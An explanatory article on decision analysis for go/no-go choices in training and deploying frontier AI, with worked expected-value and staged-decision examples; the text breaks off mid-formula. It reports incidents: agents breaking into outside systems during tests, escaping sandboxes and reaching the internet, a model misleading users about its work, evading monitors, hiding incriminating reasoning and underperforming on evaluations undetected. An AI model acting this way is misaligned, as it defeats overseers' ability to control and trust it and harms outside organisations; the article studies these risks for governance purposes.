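# Decision analysis for go/no-go choices on training and deploying frontier AI

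## What is decided at a go/no-go point, and what does decision analysis add?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models, test them, use them internally and then sell access to them. Before each of these stages, someone at the company makes a go/no-go decision, at a point called a gate. The company can continue, stop or pause. Pausing means waiting and then making the same decision again with new evidence or better safeguards.

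Decision analysis is a formal method for making choices whose results are uncertain. An analyst lists the possible actions, assigns a probability and a value to each outcome, and recommends the action with the best average result. Ronald Howard of Stanford University coined the name in 1966. Oil and drug companies use the method widely because they regularly stake large sums on projects that may fail. Frontier AI developers make a similar bet, since they spend most of the money before anyone knows what they will get for it. But the worst outcomes they worry about are much larger, and there is no track record of such outcomes to learn from.

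### From first experiments to general release

Work on a new model begins with small-scale experiments, in which researchers train much smaller models to compare designs and forecast what a large run would produce. This work can continue without approval for a later stage. Anthropic kept its small-scale research running when it postponed its next large training run in November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

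The large run is called pretraining. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The data, labour and computing power for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pretraining also creates a risk of theft, because the weights are a file, and a thief who copies it can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Part of Anthropic's reason for its delay was to set up computing systems that better protect weights against theft, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

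Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning then improves the model by having it attempt tasks, rewarding good attempts and penalising bad ones. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers usually alternate between reinforcement learning and evaluation until the model meets their specifications, so the two stages are not clearly separated.

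Both stages can have effects outside the laboratory when the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks with software tools. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents by date.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Staff use such models to write software and, increasingly, to do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internal deployment as a key source of benefits and risks, and found hardly any governance of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) names the risks of misuse, security failures and misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with the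 developers' intentions. At least one company now treats internal deployment as a separate go/no-go point. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

A company can choose how widely to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, restrictions on who gets access, and hosted access, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The company picks the first users in a limited release, while anyone can sign up in a general release. If the company keeps the weights, it can still switch the model off after release, but other developers may already have copied some of its abilities by training their own models on its outputs (distillation).

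An open-weight release, in which anyone can download the weights, has no such switch. OpenAI delayed a release of this kind in July 2025 to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the model back once it was released, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

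| Stage after the gate | What the company commits | What it can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiments | Staff time, a little computing | Nearly everything | Small sums spent |
| Pretraining | Most of a large computing budget, for weeks or months | It can halt the run and keep the weights saved so far | Computing already used; theft of the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | More computing, much skilled labour | It can return to an earlier version of the model | Anything an agent did outside the laboratory |
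| Evaluation | Time, testers' access to the model | It can end the test and close the access | Damage to outside systems during a test |
| Internal deployment | Access to the company's code, data and research | It can withdraw the access | Leaked secrets; flaws that nobody finds in code the model wrote |
| Limited release | Reputation, access for chosen users | It can withdraw the model | Harm those users have done with it |
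| General release | Reputation, contracts, access for everyone | It can withdraw a hosted model | Harm done; abilities copied by distillation; open weights |

Early decisions in the table can be as hard to reverse as later ones. Weights can be stolen from the first weeks of pretraining, and stolen weights are as impossible to recall as published ones. Yet companies tend to set their strictest standard at the end. Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe inside the company too, but that a model shipped to users has to clear an "extremely high bar". A stricter standard at the end makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but less sense for theft or for an agent that breaks out of a test, because those can happen before the model has any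 users.

### Actions, probabilities and payoffs

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a new coding model change the company's main software for a month. The actions are to grant access or to withhold it. If the model works properly, the company gains 10 (in millions of dollars, say). If the model does serious damage, the company loses 100. Withholding access leaves things as they are, at 0. The company's engineers put the chance of damage at 5 percent. The expected value of granting access is then

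0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5,

which is better than 0, so the calculation favours access. In general, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the company takes that action, V(*o*) is its payoff, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. No single month can bring in 4.5. The figure is an average over many imagined months, weighted by how likely each result is.

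The 5 percent is a degree of belief, not a frequency found by watching this model for a thousand months and counting the months in which it did damage. The philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered this reading of probability in 1931. An engineer who believes the probability is 5 percent should not care whether she wins a prize if the model does damage or if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red. Two engineers with different evidence can hold different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake.

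The bar in P(*o* | *a*) means that the probability of an outcome depends on the action chosen, though people often talk about the risk of AI as if it were one number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds. This view suits his position, since his company sells frontier models, and it leaves open how far care can reduce the risk. But he is right that the probability depends on what developers do. "Grant access" and "grant access with a human checking every change" are different actions, so each needs its own probability of damage.

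### Decision trees

When one choice leads to another, analysts draw a decision tree, which is read from left to right. A square marks a decision node, where the company chooses. A circle marks a chance node, where something outside its control happens. A triangle marks an end point with a payoff.

For example, a company at the release gate with a finished chatbot has three branches at the first square: release now, test for another month, or cancel. "Release now" leads to a circle, where either some user does serious harm with the chatbot or nobody does. "Test for another month" leads to a circle where the result is either clean or worrying. Each result leads to a new square, where the company chooses again knowing the result. "Cancel" leads to a triangle. To find the best plan, the analyst works from right to left, averaging over the branches at each circle and picking the best branch at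 each square. This procedure is called backward induction.

Whether a node in a decision tree is a square (a choice) or a circle (a chance event) depends on who is drawing the tree. A company would draw a square for whether to stop after a worrying test, because it makes that choice. A regulator who cannot compel the company to stop would have to draw a circle and estimate how likely the company is to stop.

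Every number at a circle is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given everything that has happened on the path so far. Suppose 20 of 100 models are bad, meaning they would ignore limits on what they may access. A test flags 16 of the 20 bad models and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound ones. Before the test, the chance that a given model is bad is 20 percent. Of the 76 models that pass, 4 are bad, so the chance given a pass is about 5 percent. Of the 24 that fail, 16 are bad, or two in three. The branch after a clean test should show the chance that a model which passed is bad (4 in 76), which is easy to confuse with the chance that a bad model passes (4 in 20).

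The payoffs should include only future costs and earnings. Money already spent is a sunk cost, which is the same on every branch and so can't make one branch better than another. Suppose a company has spent $300 million on pretraining, finishing the model would cost another $50 million, and the company expects the model to earn $80 million. The whole project would lose $270 million, but the company should still finish it, because finishing would gain $30 million compared with stopping now. If the expected earnings were only $40 million, the company should stop, because finishing would lose another $10 million.

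The money spent training a model may have bought something useful even if the model is never released. When OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it hoped to reuse the base model for later ones, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A company deciding whether to start pretraining should count that possible value.

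### Three things that "failure" can mean

A decision tree for AI development should split failure at each stage into separate outcomes, each with its own probability, because "failure" covers at least three quite different events.

The model may not be capable enough. For example, a company might pretrain a model for two months and find that it is no better than the last one. The company has lost money and time, but nobody outside it has lost anything.

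The model may be capable but too dangerous to use, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, at least for public release. It wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs alone, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with tasks without checking with them. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* describes the difficulty as balancing the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. So the ability that made the model worth selling was linked to the reason for holding it back. A decision tree that treats capability and danger as unrelated would leave out that link.

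The model may also cause harm during the stage itself, as in the break-ins during testing. By the next gate that harm has already happened, so even a strict review before release comes too late. Only the decision at the gate before the stage can prevent the harm, so the payoffs for that decision have to include it.

Two projects with the same chance of success can call for opposite decisions if their failures differ in severity. Suppose the chance of success is 70 percent, success has a payoff of 100, and an ordinary failure has a payoff of −20. If every failure is ordinary, the expected payoff of going ahead is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64. If 2 of the 30 percentage points of failure are instead a serious harm to outsiders, with a payoff of −5,000, the expected payoff is 70 − 5.6 − 100 = −35.6.

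The three events can also occur together. For example, a mediocre model can still break into someone's server during a test. The branches at a circle must not overlap, so the analyst has to give each such combination a separate branch.

### What the method offers and what it needs

The most modest benefit of decision analysis is that it puts assumptions in writing. A manager who thinks a release is safe enough has to write down how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and a colleague can then dispute a particular number. Colleagues can also check whether the numbers are consistent. If one team puts the chance of a serious incident during internal deployment at 10 percent, and another puts the chance of any serious incident over the model's whole life at 2 percent, at least one estimate must be wrong, because the model's whole life includes internal deployment.

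A tree is probably more useful for showing which uncertainty matters. For the coding model, granting access stops being worthwhile once the chance of damage exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If the company's experts disagree over whether the chance is 0.1 or 2 percent, they can leave that twentyfold dispute unsettled, since every figure in that range leads to the same choice. But the decision does depend on who is right if they disagree over 5 or 15 percent, and more evidence may then be worth gathering. Uncertainty about the benefit matters less here. Changing the gain from 10 to 8 or 12 moves the threshold only to about 7 or 11 percent.

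Decision analysis needs numbers, and for frontier AI some of them are little better than guesses. A drug company can look up how often earlier drugs failed in trials, but an AI developer has no such record of how often models of a new kind cause a catastrophe. Calculating with guesses can make the result look more precise than it is, and a manager who wants to release a model can adjust the guesses until the result favours release. Critics have long complained that decision analysis lets people use a calculation to avoid responsibility, and that too much analysis can keep an organisation from deciding at all. However, studies have found that quantitative rules can beat unaided judgement when there is time to use them. A company that declines to write down a probability of harm still acts as if it had one when it decides whether to release the model.

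Decision analysis is also limited because its basic theory is for a single decision maker with a single set of payoffs, and there is no equally rigorous theory for groups. A company's shareholders and the people its model might harm could agree on every branch and probability in a decision tree and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they value the outcomes differently.

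## How do AI companies and regulators make these decisions now?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for go/no-go decisions. The policies rely mostly on capability thresholds rather than expected values. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The simplest threshold rule lets the company go ahead if the model is below the threshold or has safeguards good enough for that level. To apply the rule, staff have to test the model and judge the safeguards, but they don't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or put a value on what the company would gain by continuing.

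### The companies' written rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too lasting to repair, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

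Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make an existing route to severe harm easier, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could open a new route to severe harm. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises to have them during development as well, and to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate by its own standard.

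At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. By November 2026 the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from internal deployment to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, when nobody yet knows how well the model will behave, the company depends mainly on isolating and monitoring it. Once the model has wider access, its own behaviour matters more.

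It is less clear who gathers the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic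 (2026) also said when announcing the new version that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on a roadmap for safety work and on risk reports, with rules for their outside review. It lists recommendations for the whole industry separately. It is a different kind of policy from the company's first. A risk report can inform a decision to stop, but it does not commit anyone to stopping.

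Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. An internal body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also said its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", meaning someone has to decide and state whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

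In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies stated conditions for halting development. A stated condition can be a firm commitment or only a description of what the company might do, so the count probably overstates how many companies have bound themselves.

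All three policies address competitors. Anthropic's has an appendix of commitments related to them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if other companies adopt them too. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* identified this clause as a sign of competitive pressure.

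### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a narrower, safer way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps.

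Another reason for caution came from tests of Astra, a model in development. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

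The phrase "cannot rule out" fits a 5 percent chance as well as a 60 percent chance. OpenAI acted as if Astra might well be Critical, which makes sense if the extra controls are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent. But an outsider can't check that reasoning without knowing roughly how likely OpenAI thought it was that Astra was Critical.

On 18 August the company disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the large run would be safe. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure computing environments, while a significant amount of other work stayed paused.

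OpenAI set no date for resuming. It wanted to test its safeguards and collect more evidence that the model behaved as intended. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would not be able to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a sum, but said that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. An analyst would count the delay once, as a drawback of pausing, and count the monitoring as a drawback of continuing under the new rules that lasts as long as OpenAI runs such models.

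OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and argued that the safeguards were strong enough to release it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. In one test, researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. In another test, researchers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, and Sol refused 59 percent.

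OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over the reasoning it wrote down and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The model had become better behaved in tests, but one of the main safeguards against bad behaviour had become weaker. OpenAI judged that the improvement was enough, though someone who put more weight on the monitors could have decided to wait based on the same results.

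On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training exercise bypassed its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff manually shut down the exercise two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should have paused the exercise if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

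OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause would have included the large run if it was still going. This time the company would resume only once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had staged more attacks on its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that in those exercises, teams of agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had used and restarted training on 1 October.

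Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in had been insufficient. They were, but this does not prove that restarting in August was a bad decision, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. The September exercises are stronger evidence against the decision because they found so many ways out. OpenAI could have run exercises on that scale before 28 August, and it might then have kept the run on hold.

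Two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed some of these systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

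### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the delay. The first part, published in September, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

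During the delay, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and improving the protection of its model weights. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Existing products have stayed on sale, and the company had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January.

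Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. According to Scripps News, the wait is meant to keep AI systems from building and improving their successors without people involved. METR had recently estimated, from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the speed-up came from AI.

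Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment. In a decision tree, it adds a gate between the end of training and one type of internal deployment. It gives staff time to find a problem before the model starts to influence its successor. But the wait only helps if someone uses it to test the model and is ready to act on a bad result, and a two-week wait does not by itself define which results are bad enough to act on.

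Amodei described the effect on the company's launches as "costly delays". He also called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may not have seen the delay as a serious loss, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

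Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. This is a fair reason not to count the delay as a binding commitment, but a weaker reason to doubt that it happened. As the article notes, Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

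### How a safety case supports a decision

Companies are starting to use safety cases to justify going ahead with training or deployment. A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this model cannot do serious harm by deceiving its developers". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and list their assumptions. A manager deciding whether to proceed can then see which findings the decision depends on.

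In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made a case of this kind about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could get round oversight and reason about itself and its surroundings. They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the models they tested did not show worrying levels of either ability. A model without these abilities would fail at scheming even if it tried, so the case does not depend on establishing the model's aims.

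Outside reviewers of this case could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model. If managers would have released the model whatever the case concluded, the case played no part in the decision, even if the science was sound.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also stops holding as models improve. When researchers told Astra to do badly in an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Once a model can do that, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

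OpenAI's September pause shows how a safety case can help a company decide to stop a training run. The safety case was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An agent then reached an outside chatbot, which showed that the first assumption was false, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for stopping. Because OpenAI had written the assumption down beforehand, staff did not have to first argue about whether the incident was serious enough to matter.

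A safety case covers only part of what a decision tree needs. It supports the claim that the probability of harm is low if the company goes ahead, often without an estimate of how low. It usually leaves out how much the company or the public would gain from the model, and how much safer the model would be after another month of work.

### What the law and voluntary commitments require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. A company that signs the code must choose its own criteria for which risks it will accept, and may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. This requirement is stricter than most companies' own policies in that it covers development as well as release.

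California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the California law and the EU code. GovAI notes that these laws grew partly out of the companies' voluntary policies. This may explain why they regulate how a company decides but give little guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

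Federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. Several leading companies, including Anthropic, have signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company followed its own rules at a gate, which would address part of the complaint about Anthropic's delay.

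Amodei wants Congress to go further. He has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would legally require every developer to make the kind of pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy, which fits the company's argument that it could make things worse if it paused alone.

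### What a threshold leaves out

Suppose two models have crossed the same threshold, and the safeguards for both fall slightly short of the standard. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm worth −50,000. If nothing goes wrong, one model would speed up medical research and bring a gain of 500, while the other is a slightly better chatbot and would bring 5. The expected payoff of releasing the research model is

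0.999 × 500 − 0.001 × 50,000 = 449.5,

and that of releasing the chatbot is about −45. Expected value favours releasing the first and holding back the second. A threshold rule holds back both, because it takes no account of the benefit.

There are good reasons to prefer the cruder rule, a threshold. It doesn't require an estimate of the gain, and a company could inflate such an estimate. A company can set the threshold before it knows which product it will have to delay, and outsiders can more easily see whether it broke the rule. A company can also act on a threshold without agreeing on a probability for an event that has never happened, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

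Someone still has to judge how much danger justifies a halt when setting a threshold, and again when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two managers could both accept that wording while one had in mind a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 text isn't much of a commitment because it does not state how much assurance the safeguards must give. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* raises a similar concern about Google DeepMind's policy, which it describes as improved but still dependent on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

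*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without inventing new methods. Almost none of them stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. Some of the policies have changed since that assessment in December 2025, and Anthropic's has moved further from a fixed promise to pause.

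## How does a staged decision model choose between continuing, pausing and stopping?

A staged decision model connects the gates that a threshold rule treats separately, because most of what a company gains by finishing one stage is the chance to start the next. A newly trained model earns nothing until someone uses it, so an analyst can't value training without working out what the company would do with the model.

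### The recursion

The value of being at a gate is the value of the best option there:

V_k = max(S_k, P_k, C_k).

The letter *k* numbers the gates. S_k is the value of stopping, P_k is the value of pausing and facing the same gate again later, and C_k is the expected value of going on, which analysts call the continuation value. For a stage that can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a catastrophe,

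C_k = −c_k + p_k × V_(k+1) − q_k × L,

where c_k is the cost of the stage, p_k is its chance of success, V_(k+1) is the value of being at the next gate, q_k is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the size of the loss. The remaining probability belongs to harmless failures, which count as 0. At the last gate there is no next gate, so the benefit of a successful release takes the place of V_(k+1).

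The value at each gate depends on the value at the next, so the analyst solves the gates by backward induction. *Optimal Stopping with Gaussian Processes* (2022) gives the same recursion without the option to pause. In that version, the value is the larger of the reward for stopping now and the expected reward for continuing under the best rule for all later stages. The calculation therefore assumes that whoever is in charge at each later gate will choose correctly.

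### A worked example

Suppose a company has three gates ahead of it: training, internal deployment and release. All the numbers here are invented. Stopping is worth 0, a successful release 100 and a catastrophe −2,000. (Finding defensible payoffs for a real model is a separate and harder problem.)

Release carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise succeeds. It is worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 98 − 40 = 58.

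This is more than 0, so a company that reaches the release gate should release. Internal deployment costs 5, succeeds with probability 0.90 and has a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. Success brings the company to the release gate, which is worth 58, so internal deployment is worth

−5 + 0.90 × 58 − 0.005 × 2,000 = −5 + 52.2 − 10 = 37.2.

Training costs 10, succeeds with probability 0.70 and has a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe:

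−10 + 0.70 × 37.2 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −10 + 26.04 − 2 = 14.04.

The company should therefore start training. It has a 63 percent chance of reaching the release gate. Its total chance of causing a catastrophe is about 1.7 percent, made up of 0.1 percentage points from training, 0.35 from internal deployment and 1.26 from release.

### Break-even risk

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which continuing and stopping are worth the same. At release, it is the *q* that solves

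(1 − q) × 100 − q × 2,000 = 0,

which gives q = 100/2,100, or about 4.8 percent. The company can do the same at the earlier gates by holding the chance of success fixed and asking how much risk the stage could carry before its value fell to 0.

| Stage after the gate | Cost | Chance of success | Risk of catastrophe | Value of continuing | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 70% | 0.1% | 14.04 | 0.8% |
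| Internal deployment | 5 | 90% | 0.5% | 37.2 | 2.4% |
| Release | 0 | 98% | 2% | 58 | 4.8% |

Earlier stages can justify less risk. A company about to release is one step from a benefit of 100, while a company about to train still faces costs, possible failures and other dangers before it gets there. The usual practice is the reverse, with the strictest standard at the end. Safeguards during training don't necessarily have to be stronger, though, since training may be much less dangerous.

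A risk at one gate also lowers the value of continuing at earlier gates. If the release risk were 4 percent, releasing a finished model would still be worth 16, but internal deployment would be worth −0.6. The company should then release a model that is already finished, but should not start internal deployment of a model it hopes to release later.

Some published scenarios involve risks far above these. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper treats these figures as illustrations and also reports results for a lower case, with 25 and 10 percent. These probabilities cover a whole period of development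 rather than a single release, so they don't replace the 2 percent directly. But someone who accepts even the 10 percent figure would need a benefit much larger than 100, or a loss much smaller than 2,000, to justify going ahead.

### Adding a pause

Now suppose the company can pause once before release. The pause halves the release risk to 1 percent, but the delay cuts the benefit from 100 to 90. Pausing and then releasing is worth

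0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 89.1 − 20 = 69.1,

which beats the 58 from releasing at once. The pause gives up about 10 in benefit and avoids 20 in expected harm. It also makes the earlier stages more attractive. With the pause available, internal deployment is worth 47.19 and training 21.03, half as much again as before.

The pause is better than immediate release as long as the benefit B after the delay satisfies

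0.99 × B − 20 > 58,

or B above about 78.8. The company could lose a fifth of the benefit and still be right to wait. A rival that launched a similar product during the pause might push the benefit below that. Alternatively, if the benefit does fall to 90, the pause needs to bring the risk down only from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent. A manager who doubts that a month of safety work will halve the risk may still believe that it will remove a quarter.

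Leaving the pause out of the decision model can lead a company to cancel a good project. If the release risk were 6 percent, immediate release would be worth −26, and a company that considered only "go" and "stop" would stop. A pause that halved the risk to 3 percent would make release worth 27.3. A company that judges its AI model too dangerous to release today therefore has reason to compare stopping with pausing before choosing either.

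One advantage of pausing at the last gate is that it delays only the models that get that far. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the timing of far more powerful AI from the standpoint of people alive now. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But a late pause doesn't prevent theft or an escape during training, so the advice depends on most of the danger coming after the last gate.

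### Why the option to stop can justify starting

Economists developed this kind of model for research projects. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, considered a project that pays off only if every stage is completed. The company pays for each stage as it goes, learns more about the final benefit, and can stop at any point. They found that being able to review the project along the way makes it more attractive to start, because the company can continue after good news and abandon the project after bad news.

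They derived an exact rule for the case where the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of how much the remaining work could change the estimate. The company should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

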